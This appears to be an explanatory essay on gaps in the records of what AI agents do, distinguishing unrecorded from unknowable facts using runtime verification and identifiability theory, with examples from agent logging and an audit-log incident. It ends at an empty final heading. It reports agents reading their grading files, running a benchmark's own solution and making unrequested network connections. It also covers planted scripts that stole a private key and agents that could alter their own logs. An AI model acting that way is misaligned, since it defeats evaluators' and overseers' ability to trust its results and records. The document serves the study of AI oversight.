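# Unrecorded or unknowable: two kinds of gap in the record of what an AI system did

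## What an AI system does and which parts of it are recorded

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses what to do next and other software carries it out. A person gives the agent a task in ordinary language, such as repairing code or comparing prices, and the agent works through it by opening files, running commands and visiting websites, sometimes for hours. Usually nobody watches all of this as it happens, so the companies that run agents, their auditors and accident investigators depend on records such as logs, saved conversations, files the agent left behind and the request history of a website it visited.

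Here, a "run" means everything that happens between the task and the result, and records cover only part of it. A piece may be missing because nobody kept it, or because the people asking could not have had it, however careful everyone had been. Both kinds of gap look much the same in a log, and knowing what a run consists of and who keeps which parts helps explain why.

### From prompt to result

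In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) gives the example of a user who asks Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The program on the user's computer is a harness, which Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, defines as the tools, instructions and other infrastructure that let a language model interact with files and software. The model normally runs on OpenAI's servers. It consists of weights, billions of numbers that are fixed during training and stay the same from one request to the next. A developer has to keep the weights for as long as it offers the model, so they are among the more durable parts of the system. However, Hagar warns that the model name a user requests may not correspond to one stable model, in which case a log that records only the name is not enough to identify which weights ran.

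The harness sends the model much more than the user's sentence. Codex adds general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, and the current directory. OpenAI's server then arranges these pieces and adds a system message whose content the server controls, so a log kept only on the user's computer may not contain the full context, meaning all the text the model receives. Some harnesses also insert memories, which are facts saved from earlier conversations, in messages the user never sees. In an experiment with six models and fixed search results, Hagar found that a memory of the user's preference for one publisher raised that publisher's presence among the first three cited sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. Someone who later read only the question and the answer could not tell that a memory had affected the citations.

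According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. Its Responses API (the interface Codex uses) stores response data for at least 30 days unless the customer turns storage off. Approved customers can have their content left out of the logs, an arrangement called zero data retention. Two Anthropic documents describe that company's retention differently. *How long do you store my organization’s data?* commits it to deleting API inputs and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions. *API and data retention* describes conversation content as not retained by default, except for a group of Anthropic's most capable models, for which the company requires 30 days' retention. An investigator would want Anthropic to confirm which description applied on the day in question. Conversations flagged by Anthropic's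 automated safety systems can be kept for up to two years.

Next, the server turns the context into tokens, which are integers that each stand for a word or part of a word. The tokens pass through the model's layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The model uses the last activations to compute a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick one token more or less at random. The software adds that token to the sequence, and the computation repeats for the next one, dozens of times for a single sentence.

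Usually only the drawn tokens remain after this computation. Providers temporarily keep some of the activations, the key and value tensors, because a later request that begins with the same tokens can reuse them, which saves time and money. OpenAI may keep them in encrypted form on the machine that computed them, for no more than 24 hours. Anthropic holds its equivalent in memory for the lifetime of the cache and then deletes it. Neither company describes this cache as a record for anyone to inspect. The scores of the tokens that were not drawn are normally lost too, unless the customer asked for them.

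Many current models write out reasoning before they act. This text, the chain of thought, consists of tokens like any other output, so a provider could hand over all of it. Codex instead receives a summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. According to Bolin, when a customer has zero data retention, OpenAI keeps the decryption key but not the data, and the harness sends the block back with each new request. OpenAI can therefore read the block when it arrives, but the customer, who holds it between requests, cannot.

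In Bolin's example, the model then produces a tool call, a request in a fixed format to run a command that prints the README file. The model cannot run commands itself, so the harness runs it on the user's computer, appends the output to the context and sends the context back to the server. This loop repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. That message may be only one line long, and Bolin points out that the main product is often the code changed on the user's computer.

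People who review agents mostly work from the transcript, the stored sequence of a model's inputs, outputs, visible reasoning and tool calls. How long it is kept depends heavily on the product. For organisations that use its Compliance API, Anthropic stores transcripts of sessions run on users' own machines for six years by default. The transcript can also differ from the context the model was given. When a conversation grows too long for the context window, the limit on how many tokens a model can handle at once, Codex replaces the accumulated context with a shorter list that includes an encrypted item. The model continues from that list, and the earlier context survives only if someone saved it.

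Suppose the model now calls an installation tool to fetch a program that draws diagrams. The tool contacts a server, downloads a file and returns the word "installed". That word enters the transcript, but the server's address is included only if the tool's author arranged for it. Traces of the download may remain on the computer that ran the tool. If the tool ran on the customer's own machine, the customer decides how long they last. OpenAI deletes data from its temporary containers when they expire, while Anthropic keeps data from its code-execution containers for up to 30 days. The server may also keep its own log. Anthropic notes, for example, that website publishers might retain the addresses an agent fetched, under their own policies.

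### Where the logs are taken

None of these records exists unless someone has set up a logger to make it. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and sorted the places where logging happens into three levels. Execution-level logging follows a whole run and links its events. Invocation-level logging records individual calls to a model or a tool, with their arguments and results if the designer chose to keep them. Communication-level logging records exchanges between agents, or between an agent and another component, such as a message that delegates a job.

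The loggers also differ in whether they record from inside or outside the agent. Most of the systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed build logging into the harness, where the software has direct access to the agent's steps. A smaller group intercepts traffic from outside. One of these, AgentSight, attaches probes to the operating system's kernel and to the encryption layer, so it records both the exchanges with the model and the effects on the machine without relying on the agent's code. Outside probes capture less context, however. A probe can record that a program opened a file at 14:02, but somebody still has to work out which step of which agent's plan that belonged to. Only a few systems combine the two approaches.

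Wang and colleagues found that local activity (model calls, tool calls, inputs, outputs and timings) is well covered. Coverage is weaker for interactions across components, an agent's reasoning and the permissions under which it acted. Their review covers published research and leaves out industrial documentation, so it describes what researchers build, which may be more or less detailed than what a given company has enabled.

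OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft of a widely used open standard for tracing software, is a better clue to ordinary commercial practice. The draft recommends that a log of a model call include the number of input and output tokens, and it requires the name of the requested model where available. Input messages, output messages and system instructions are all "opt-in", with a warning that they are likely to contain sensitive information. A company can therefore follow the draft fully and still have a log from which an auditor can learn when the agent called a model and that the call used 180 tokens, but not what the agent wrote.

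Logs can be much fuller. Hagar's research harness saves the complete context before each model call, the exact request to the provider, every tool definition and tool call, how each memory was handled, and any change to files in the workspace. But a harness that calls a model on a provider's servers receives only what the provider returns, which normally doesn't include activations.

### What an auditor may look at

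How much an outside auditor can see depends on the access the developer grants. With the least access, the auditor can only send the model queries and read its answers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) call this black-box access in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Because queries produce new runs, they can establish that a model is capable of some behaviour, or prone to it, but they give at most a hint about what happened in a particular past run.

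Transcripts record past runs, but developers are warier of sharing them. Charnock and colleagues place full transcripts of a company's internal tests at the highest of their three levels of disclosure because they can contain hazardous details or reveal weaknesses in safeguards.

Grey-box access gives the auditor some of the model's internals, such as logits and certain activations, and white-box access lets the auditor view and alter the internal states freely. Tests that use this access can uncover behaviour that queries miss. Developers worry about theft, because outsiders can work out facts about a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it returns, and with deeper access perhaps the weights themselves. Charnock and colleagues think developers can reduce this risk by letting auditors run their analyses through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers.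 However, white-box access applies mainly to runs that the auditor starts, and it helps the auditor examine an old run only if somebody kept that run's tokens.

Other information comes from outside the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "outside-the-box access" for access to information about training and deployment, including code, documentation and internal test results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives a much longer list, which includes system logs, monitoring dashboards, records of computing use, incident reports, approval e-mails and interviews with staff. One kind of access does not necessarily include another. An auditor who has the complete weights but no system logs cannot learn from the model which websites an agent visited in March.

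In practice, auditors have often had little of this. Charnock and colleagues report that developers commonly restrict outside evaluators to black-box access. They also report that two organisations had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Developers sometimes provide a statement instead of the underlying material. OpenAI, for example, attested to METR, an evaluation organisation, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own internal results. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, so for now auditors take part of the record on trust.

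### One missing connection

An auditor with the transcript of the README task might want to know whether the agent contacted a specific server belonging to an attacker when the installation tool fetched its program. The auditor may examine anything on the agent's computer. The transcript contains the tool call and the word "installed", but there is no network log for that hour.

One explanation is that the tool downloaded the file directly and somebody had switched off the network log, perhaps to save disk space. If the log had been on, it would have recorded the connection, and the auditor could have looked it up in a minute.

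But the tool may instead have passed the request to another company's service, which downloaded the file on its own machines. The network log was off in this case too, but turning it on would not have identified the server, because it would have listed only the connection to the service. The service's reply would also have been the same whichever server it used. The other company may well know which server supplied the file, but its records are outside the auditor's terms, and nothing the auditor is allowed to use could have shown this.

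The auditor cannot tell from the transcript alone which of these stories is true, yet they call for different responses. If the first is true, the remedy is to keep the log running next time and ask who turned it off. If the second is true, even a perfect log on the agent's computer would not help, and the auditor should seek wider access or report that the question cannot be answered with the current access. The same difficulty can arise over any part of a run, from the activations behind a single word to the files on somebody else's machine. When the records leave a question about an AI system's behaviour unanswered, could any method available to the observer have answered it, and how would the observer know?

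## How to define the difference between unrecorded and unrecordable

A gap in the record of a run is contingent if some permitted method would have closed it, had it been in use, and structural if no permitted method could have. The permitted methods are a stated class of instruments and analyses, such as everything that runs on the user's computer. Whether a gap is contingent or structural also depends on what the observer wants to know, which runs were possible, and what the existing records contain.

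AI researchers have no settled terms for this distinction, and the two definitions draw on older fields. Runtime verification, a branch of computer science, is the study of what an observer can conclude about a program by watching it run. Identifiability theory is about whether data can ever determine the unknown numbers in an equation. Control engineers have asked since 1960 whether a machine's output is enough to work out its internal state. Kalman introduced this property as "observability", as Villaverde (2018) recounts in *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems*. Statisticians have a related theory of missing data, and some researchers have begun to study the observability of language models.

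Much of this work treats the means of observation as given. But *Fault Diagnosis with Dynamic Observers* (2010) points out that observing an event usually requires a sensor, and that engineers can choose which sensors to use. The distinction between contingent and structural gaps depends on that choice.

### Runs that look the same

Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes an observer by an observation function. A run is a sequence of steps, and certain facts hold at each step, such as that the agent reads a file or that an error occurs. The function keeps the facts the observer can see and drops the rest. Two runs are indistinguishable if the function turns them into the same sequence. The observer knows that something happened only if it happened in every possible run that looks the same to the observer.

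An instrument can be described in the same way. Let r be the run that took place and q(r) the true answer to the question about it. Let o_m(r) be everything the observer would have on file if instrument m had been running alongside the existing ones. Suppose that the existing records leave the question open. Then:

- The gap is structural if, for every permitted m, there is a possible run r′ with o_m(r′) = o_m(r) but q(r′) ≠ q(r).
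- The gap is contingent if, for at least one permitted m, there is no such run r′.

Each statement is the negation of the other, so every gap is one kind or the other, even if nobody can tell which.

If two instruments can run together, the pair must also count as an instrument. For example, one log might list the job number under which an agent requested a download, and another might list job numbers with the servers that supplied the files. Neither log is enough to identify the server, but an auditor who has both can match the numbers. Bollig also covers observers who do not pool what they see, so at least one of them must reach the answer alone. Under that rule, the server would remain unknown.

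The definitions assume that the extra instrument would not have changed the run. If a monitor slows an agent down enough to change what it does, the monitor records a different run, and we can only guess what it would have captured in the original.

### An agent that may have sent a file

Suppose an agent has only two possible runs. In one, it reads a file, sends the contents to an outside address and stops. In the other, it reads the file and stops. The logger can record reading and stopping but not sending, so both runs leave the same two lines, and nobody can tell from the log whether the agent sent anything.

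| Instrument | Record of "read, send, stop" | Record of "read, stop" | Enough to answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing log | read, stop | read, stop | No |
| Existing log and a network log | read, stop; one outgoing connection | read, stop; no connection | Yes |
| Existing log with numbered steps | 1 read, 3 stop | 1 read, 2 stop | Yes |

A network log would distinguish the two runs, so the gap is contingent if the rules permit one. Suppose instead that the rules forbid a network log, perhaps because it would also capture other people's traffic, and that nobody may change the format of the existing log. The existing log is then the only permitted instrument. Both runs look the same in it, so the gap is structural relative to that log, even though the agent's behavior is the same whether or not a network log is permitted.

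The last row shows how easily an observer can overlook an instrument. If the logger numbers every step, including those it leaves out, the missing number 2 shows that the agent sent the file, because sending is the only unlogged step this agent can take. By default, Bollig's observation functions also leave a blank for each step with nothing visible in it, and the observer can count the blanks, but a real log may leave no blank.

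A gap is therefore structural only relative to a stated class of methods. In the README task, a download through another company's service leaves a structural gap for an auditor who can examine only the user's computer. If the allowed methods also included reading that service's logs, and those logs could have listed the server, the same gap would be contingent.

Permitted methods can also include analysis of the program itself, which can rule out some of the runs that an observer would otherwise have to consider. Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019), in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, study rules that relate a program's runs to one another. A simple, if artificial, example is a rule that every run must have an opposite, a run that sends a message exactly when the first one does not. A monitor that treats the program as a black box, so that any run might come next, can never confirm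 or refute this rule. But if somebody reads the code and finds that the program always begins by sending a message, they can conclude that no run has an opposite and the rule is broken.

Stucki and colleagues apply the approach to data minimisation, the principle that a program should collect only data it uses. Their prototype monitors the program as it runs and uses an automated analysis of the code to decide questions that the observed runs do not settle. It can still return no verdict if the analysis is too imprecise, so permission to analyse a program does not guarantee an answer.

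Permission to start new runs can also matter. Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando (2022), in *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now*, consider the property that none of a system's possible runs begins with a certain event. For an agent, the event might be deleting a file. If a run begins with reading a file instead, an observer will learn nothing more about this property by watching that run for longer. If the observer may restart the agent, a new run could begin with a deletion, which would refute the property. That would show what the agent can do, but the auditor of a past run often wants to know what the agent did in that run.

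### What it takes to prove each verdict

Identifying one permitted instrument that would have closed a gap is enough to prove that the gap is contingent. But the instrument has to distinguish the actual run from every possible run with a different answer, and testing it on two examples may not show that it does. Suppose the question is whether the agent sent the file. A network log settles this only if the network was the only way out. If the agent could also have copied the file to a shared folder, an empty network log would leave the question open.

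A structural verdict is harder to support because it is a claim about every permitted instrument. Ten loggers that fail to capture an event are weak evidence about an eleventh. An investigator can check every instrument in a small class, but even a finite class can be too large to check exhaustively. Computer scientists have studied a similar problem, which is to decide, from a model of a system, whether any set of n observable event types would let an observer detect a fault. *Dynamic Observers for Fault Diagnosis of Timed Systems* (2010) proves that this problem is PSPACE-complete for systems with clocks. It is therefore among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and the known methods for such problems can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the model.

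For a large or open-ended class of instruments, the investigator needs an argument about something that all its members have in common. The relay in the README task allows such an argument because every permitted instrument reads data on the user's computer. If two possible runs leave every byte on that computer the same at every moment, no such instrument can tell them apart, including instruments that nobody has built yet. This conclusion depends on the premise about the bytes. If the service replies a few milliseconds faster through one server than through another, a precise clock on the user's computer might be enough to tell the runs apart.

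Stucki and colleagues prove their impossibility result in a similar way. If the rule is that every run must have an opposite, any finite collection of observed runs is compatible with the program either following or breaking it. The program follows the rule if it is capable of every conceivable run, because each run then has its opposite. It breaks the rule if every run goes on to send a message at the same later moment, because no run then has an opposite. The proof doesn't depend on how a particular monitor works, so it covers every monitor that treats the program as a black box.

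If a new discovery adds an instrument to the permitted class, a structural gap may become contingent, but a contingent gap stays contingent because the instrument that would have closed it is still there. Calling a gap structural therefore carries a risk of being overturned that calling it contingent does not. The risk is greatest when the class is vague, since "no method available to anyone" is much harder to reason about than "no software on this computer".

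### Events that reveal themselves later

An unlogged event leaves no gap in the record if it can be inferred from later events. A system is diagnosable with delay D if, whenever an unlogged error occurs, an observer can be certain D steps later that it occurred. Bollig traces this property, called diagnosability, to work by Sampath and colleagues in 1995.

Suppose an agent's log marks ordinary steps "p" but omits an error that the agent may make at some point. In one of Bollig's examples, the error always puts the system into a recovery mode two steps later, and the log marks each step from then on "r". Nothing else leads to recovery, so an observer who finds an "r" knows that an error has occurred. The system is therefore diagnosable with a delay of two steps.

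In another example, the system carries on as usual after an error. The log shows p, p, p without end whether or not there was an error, so this system is not diagnosable. Waiting longer or reading the log more carefully would not reveal whether an error occurred.

There is also a case in between, where recovery always follows the error but the number of ordinary steps before it has no upper limit. The observer will eventually learn of every error, but no fixed D is long enough for all of them. An auditor whose log stops a fixed number of steps after an error will therefore miss some errors, however large that number is. Bollig calls such a system diagnosable only in an unbounded sense, which is weaker than the standard definition.

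The test for diagnosability is a search for two runs that look the same. A system fails for a given delay D exactly when one possible run contains an error, another is still free of errors D steps after that point, and both have produced the same observations throughout. If the model has finitely many states, a computer can search for such a pair in time polynomial in the size of the model and the delay. For a single observer, being able to detect errors also means being able to rule them out. If D steps are always enough to discover an error, an observer of an error-free run can be certain that none had occurred up to D steps earlier. Bollig shows that this equivalence does not hold when several observers each rely on their own view.

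A system that is not diagnosable has a gap in at least some of its runs, but the gap need not be structural. Diagnosability is defined for a given observation function, and a different instrument might record the error directly. Some errors may also still be detectable with the original instrument. The stronger property, that an observer can never be sure the event took place, is called opacity, and people who work on computer security often want it. For example, when a patient opens a confidential file, the designer wants outsiders to see what looks like ordinary activity and never be able to conclude that the file was opened.

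### Questions that no finite record can settle

Sometimes a question has no answer even though the log is complete. Suppose an agent looks after a company's servers with no planned end date, and a rule requires it to check the backups infinitely often. Logicians write this as GF p, where p means that the agent checks the backups. After a thousand days of regular checks, the agent could continue in the same way, or it could have made its last check that morning. After a thousand days without a check, it could still begin tomorrow and never stop. Any finite record is therefore compatible with both keeping and breaking the rule.

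A property is monitorable if, whatever an observer has seen so far, some possible continuation would settle whether it holds. Bollig credits the notion to Pnueli and Zaks in 2006. The backup rule fails this test even for an observer who sees every detail of every step, so a better logger would not help. In practice, such a rule can often be rewritten so that an observer could settle it. For example, if the rule requires a check at least once every 24 hours, a single day without one proves a violation.

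Monitorability is weaker than the word suggests, because it guarantees only that an observer always has some chance of reaching a verdict. For example, the rule that an agent must never contact a certain server is monitorable because one contact would refute it. But if the agent behaves well, the observer can never confirm the rule while the run continues.

Whether a gap is structural can also depend on how a run begins. Ciccone and colleagues describe a property that holds if a run starts with event a and event b happens later, or if it starts with event c and event d keeps recurring forever. If the run starts with a, the first later b shows that the property holds, but if it starts with c, no finite record can show whether d will keep recurring. Their monitors recognise the second case and stop, so that nobody keeps watching a run that can't yield an answer. This is one reason to ask whether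 a gap is structural for a particular run as well as for the system as a whole.

### More data or a different measurement

Other questions concern quantities. Suppose an agent makes a calls per hour to a language model and uses b tokens in each call. The company's bill lists only the total number of tokens, y, after t hours, so that

y = a·b·t.

If the bill shows 6,000 tokens after one hour and 12,000 after two, the agent may have made 2 calls an hour with 3,000 tokens each, or 6 calls an hour with 1,000 each. Any pair whose product is 6,000 fits equally well. Reading the bill every second for a year would confirm the product but leave the number of calls per hour and the tokens per call as uncertain as before.

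Identifiability theorists call a and b structurally non-identifiable. *On structural and practical identifiability* (Wieland, Hauber and colleagues, 2021) defines a parameter as structurally identifiable if two sets of parameter values can produce the same output only when they agree on that parameter. The test in *Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) is whether an analyst could determine the parameter from infinite data without noise, which is impossible for the bill. An analyst can also detect the problem by fixing a at a series of values and choosing the best b for each. The fit is equally good each time, so a graph of its quality against a is flat.

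Now suppose that the analyst wants only the number of tokens per hour, and that each reading contains a random error:

y = a·t + noise.

The slope a is structurally identifiable, but a few readings may not estimate it precisely. If the errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the variance of the estimate is σ² divided by the sum of the squared times. If σ is 300 tokens and each reading is taken one hour into a separate run, the typical error is 150 tokens an hour with 4 readings and 30 with 100. This is a problem of practical identifiability, so more data of the same kind helps.

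Researchers define the practical version differently. Preston and colleagues say broadly that the uncertainty has to be acceptably low, so the answer depends on how much precision someone needs. Wieland and colleagues require only that the confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, be finite. By their standard, the noisy bill is good enough from the first reading, even if the range is too wide to be useful.

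A gap can be contingent even when the missing quantities are structurally, and not just practically, non-identifiable. Alsammani (2026), in *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia*, says that additional data cannot help "under a fixed measurement scheme". A new kind of measurement may help. If the company had received a bill that also listed the number of calls, the analyst would have known a and could have worked out b by division. Where the rules allow such a bill, the gap is contingent, although a and b are structurally non-identifiable from the bill the company received. The gap is structural only if the problem persists under every permitted measurement scheme.

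Villaverde gives a medical example of the same form, a model of blood sugar with one parameter for the rate at which the body produces insulin and another for how strongly insulin acts. If doctors measure only glucose and the mass of insulin-producing cells, halving one parameter and doubling the other leaves every measurement unchanged. These measurements therefore can't determine the two parameters or the insulin level. Sampling the same quantities more often would waste time and money, but learning either parameter from another source would resolve the ambiguity.

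"Structural observability" has a different meaning in control theory, where it describes the pattern of connections in a system, including which variables influence which others and which ones the sensors read. If one choice of numerical values for those connections makes the internal state recoverable, then almost every choice does, as *On the Limited Communication Analysis and Design for Decentralized Estimation* (2018) explains. The exceptions form a set of measure zero, according to *On the genericity properties in networked estimation* (2012), so values drawn at random would practically never be among them. *Structural Systems Theory* (2020) traces this line of work to a 1974 paper by Lin on the related idea of structural controllability.

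Two leaking tanks with a single gauge for their combined contents illustrate the difference. If the tanks drain at different known rates, an engineer can work out how much each one held from the way the total falls. If they drain at exactly the same rate, the engineer can know only the total. A control theorist would call the arrangement structurally observable in both cases, because almost any pair of rates would let the engineer work out the separate amounts. But if the rates are equal and the engineer is permitted to use only the gauge, the contents of each tank are a structural gap.

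### Gaps that are only partly open

Records often narrow down an answer without settling it. *Dynamic Observers for Fault Diagnosis of Timed Systems* uses "mask" for an arrangement in which an observer learns that one of two events occurred but not which. Conditional entropy, a quantity from information theory, measures how much uncertainty such a record leaves on average. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss.

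Suppose an agent connects to one of four hosts (computers on a network), each equally likely. The uncertainty is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the host. Hosts A1 and A2 belong to subnet A, a section of the network, and B1 and B2 belong to subnet B. The existing log lists only the subnet, which narrows the host to two possibilities and leaves 1 bit of uncertainty.

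How much of the remaining bit could have been recorded depends on what the permitted instruments can observe. Suppose every permitted instrument can reach subnet A, but none can observe anything past the relay in front of subnet B. A full connection log would then have identified the host whenever the agent used A, but added no information whenever it used B.

| Records | Bits left if the agent used A | Bits left if it used B | Average |
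|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Existing log, subnet only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best permitted log | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The structural part of the gap is the uncertainty that remains with the best permitted instrument, in this case 0.5 bits. The contingent part is the uncertainty that instrument would have removed, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits. Let Q be the answer, O the existing records and O_m the records with instrument m added. The structural part is the smallest value of H(Q | O_m) over all permitted m, and the contingent part is H(Q | O) minus that value.

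These halves are averages over many runs. In any single run, the investigator can tell from the logged subnet which kind of gap it is. If the subnet is A, the whole missing bit is contingent, and it makes sense to ask why there was no full connection log. If the subnet is B, the whole bit is structural, and a full log would have made no difference.

The measure also depends on probabilities, unlike the definitions of the two kinds of gap. Suppose that within subnet B the agent picks B1 nine times out of ten. The uncertainty behind the relay falls from 1 bit to about 0.47, and the structural part of the average falls from 0.5 to about 0.23. The investigator can now make a better guess, but the relay still hides which machine the agent picked and B2 is still possible, so the gap in a run that used B remains structural. The question can also be important even when the number of bits is small,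 because B2 might be the attacker's machine.

The investigator also needs the nine-in-ten figure, which can't come from the existing records because they are the same for B1 and B2 however often the agent uses each. It might come from tests in which the relay's own log could be inspected, if there is reason to think the agent behaved the same way in them. Without such evidence, the investigator can still give an upper limit. The uncertainty between two candidates is at most one bit, so if the agent uses subnet B in half of its runs, the structural part is at most 0.5 bits.

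## How records go missing and when they can be rebuilt

Someone who investigates a contingent gap a month after the run can no longer switch on the instrument that would have closed it, but may still find the answer another way. An unrecorded fact is recoverable if someone can work it out from surviving records or by repeating a computation. It is lost if an instrument could have recorded it but nobody can recover it now.

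The test for whether an answer can be recovered resembles the test for a contingent gap, with the surviving traces in place of an instrument. Let s_t(r) be everything run r left behind that still exists at time t. The answer q(r) is recoverable at time t if every possible run r′ with s_t(r′) = s_t(r) also has q(r′) = q(r). For example, the network log was off when the agent may have sent a file to an outside address, but the receiving server may have kept its own log. While that log exists, runs with and without an upload leave different traces, and anyone allowed to read the log can find out which took place. If the server's owner deletes the log and no other trace of the upload remains, the answer is lost, although the gap is still contingent.

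### Nobody installed an instrument

Many gaps exist because the people who ran an agent kept only its transcript. The smallest unit in a transcript is one action, so if an agent runs a script, the transcript contains the command and whatever the script printed, but not the files the script opened or the computers it contacted.

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that starts an agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer cut off from the real one, and logs the agent's network traffic and system calls from outside. A system call is a request from a program to the operating system, for example to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. A script that the agent starts has to make system calls too, so AgentSpy also records the script's activity.

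In one test, an agent had to find the invented references in a bibliography. It wrote a short script to look up seven titles on Crossref, a register of academic publications. The transcript showed this as a single action, but AgentSpy recorded 35 connections to Crossref. The agent later ran a script to search Google Scholar, but the script stopped with an error. A reader could not tell from the transcript whether the script had contacted any server before it failed, but the system calls showed that it had not.

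The same difference matters more when a script is malicious. In an example from Bühler and colleagues, an attacker has tampered with the instructions and scripts supplied for the bibliography task. The transcript contains one command that finished without an error. The system calls show that a program opened the user's private key, a secret file used for logging in to other computers, and then connected to a server unrelated to the task.

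To find out what successful results can conceal, the researchers ran three models on 77 tasks, three times each. In 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed the tests. Two of the researchers read AgentSpy's reports on those 88 combinations and found activity unrelated to the task in 16 (18.2%), most often network access that nobody had asked for. In six (7%), all with the same model, the agent had read the files used to grade it. In 15 (17%), the agent had reached the result without some or all of the guidance supplied with the task, and in two of those it had run the benchmark's own solution.

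The percentages come from a comparison with test results, so they do not measure how much a transcript leaves out. An agent that reads a grading file with an ordinary command probably leaves that command in its transcript. The researchers also counted a combination if at least one of its three runs showed the behaviour, so the share of individual runs that showed it may be lower.

AgentSpy also leaves gaps. In 25 further runs with planted malicious scripts, the agent carried out the attack 18 times, and AgentSpy raised an alert in 14 of those 18. The four attacks it missed all changed a setting inside the folder where the agent was allowed to work, which none of AgentSpy's rules covered. AgentSpy's fuller reports omit very frequent system calls, including most of those that act on a file already open. An investigator could therefore learn that the agent opened a file but not how much of it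 the agent read.

Concern about speed is probably not a good reason to go without such a monitor. Bühler and colleagues found no significant slowdown in any of 12 comparisons, although with ten runs on each side they could have detected only a large one.

To recover the connections an unrecorded run made, an investigator needs traces left by that run, because repeating the task with AgentSpy switched on may produce different connections. In the three runs of the bibliography task, which used the same model and instructions, the agent searched Bing and DuckDuckGo in one run and contacted neither in the other two. The researchers also scored the similarity of repeated runs from 0, for runs with no commands, files or servers in common, to 1, for runs that used the same ones in the same proportions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 0.60.

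### The audit log that lost three months of events

Records can also go missing when a logging system is in place but fails. OpenAI keeps an audit log for business customers that lists administrative changes to their accounts, such as the creation of an API key, a secret string that lets a program use the account. The log does not contain what a model wrote, but a customer might need it to find out whether a person or a program made a key that an attacker later used.

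According to an incident report on its status page, OpenAI split one large service into several smaller ones in November 2025. Each new service needed a particular setting to send events to the audit log. One service had the wrong setting and dropped its audit events. OpenAI's monitoring should have revealed the problem, but an unrelated fault in the same part of the system had disrupted it. The company also had no alert for a fall in the number of events, and it learned of the failure only when customers reported it.

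OpenAI opened an incident at 16:47 Pacific time on February 19, 2026. Its engineers found error messages about failed log writes, traced them to the missing setting, and deployed a correction at 19:04, but it worked only for new events. The next day, the company asked Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for a detailed history of changes to the database, but Azure did not have one. OpenAI's own system for copying database changes had not stored the full history either. On February 22, the engineers began to rebuild what they could from other data.

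The failure affected 18 types of event, and what OpenAI could recover depended on what its other systems had happened to keep.

| What the customer wants to know | What OpenAI still had | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Whether someone created a key, deleted a project or accepted an invitation | Other stored data about the event | Entry rebuilt, without the person or program responsible |
| How a key, project, user, organisation, service account or usage limit changed | The latest update to each | Latest update rebuilt, earlier ones missing |
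| Who or what made the change, and from which internet address | Nothing | Lost |

The middle row covers six event types. Suppose an administrator raised a project's limit from 100 to 1,000 requests a minute in December and lowered it in January. An entry rebuilt from the latest update would show the January change, but the customer could not tell from it when the higher limit began or how often the limit had changed before, because every history that ends with the same update leaves the same data.

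The bottom row applies to all 18 types. Each entry should have had an "actor" field, which lists the user or API key behind a change and, for someone who was logged in, details such as the internet address and browser. No other system at OpenAI had stored these details, and the company describes them as lost. But it suggests that customers check their own identity and change-management logs. If a customer's sign-in records show that only one administrator was logged in when a key appeared, the customer may be able to work out who created it, even though OpenAI can't.

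OpenAI has since added an alert for unexpected drops in each type of event. It is also adding the actor details to the database, which would give it a second source if the log failed again.

### Records that somebody thinned out, deleted or changed

Busy services produce so many records that their operators often keep only a random sample. If a company stores 1 run in 100 and an agent did something unusual in just one run, the chance that the company has a record of it is 1%. If agents did the same thing in k runs, the chance that at least one is in the sample is 1 − 0.99^k, which is 63% for 100 runs and 95% for 300. A sample can therefore be quite good for finding out whether agents ever behave in a certain way, but it will usually be missing any particular run that someone wants to investigate. Some operators also keep every run with an error, but this helps only if the run in question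 produced an error.

Companies also delete records on purpose, often on a fixed schedule, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Privacy rules can require deletion after a certain time or forbid storage altogether, and the kind of gap depends on which rule applies. Suppose a hospital may keep the messages between a patient and an agent for 30 days. Someone who asks on day 31 what the messages said faces a contingent gap, because a permitted log did contain the answer. If the hospital may not store the messages in any form, and only lawful methods count as permitted, then no permitted log could have contained them. That gap is structural unless some other permitted record would have revealed what the messages said.

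A company can delete a text but keep its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text so that two different texts practically never have the same one. An investigator cannot work backwards from the hash to a long message. But if the patient has a copy of the message, the investigator can compute the copy's hash and check that it matches the one the company kept.

Other records exist but belong to someone else, like the change history OpenAI hoped to get from Azure. If the rules allow an investigator to ask for such records, the gap they would fill is contingent, but the investigator can't control how long the owner keeps them. A website might delete its request history after a week, before anyone outside knows there is something to investigate.

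A record can also survive in an altered form, and it matters whether someone can reverse the change. If a program shifted every time in a log by one hour, an investigator who finds the mistake can shift them back. If the program rounded every time to the nearest hour, many different sequences of events would produce the same log, so the log alone could not establish their order. An agent with permission to write to its own logs could also alter them, so a copy it cannot access is stronger evidence.

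### Recomputing what nobody stored

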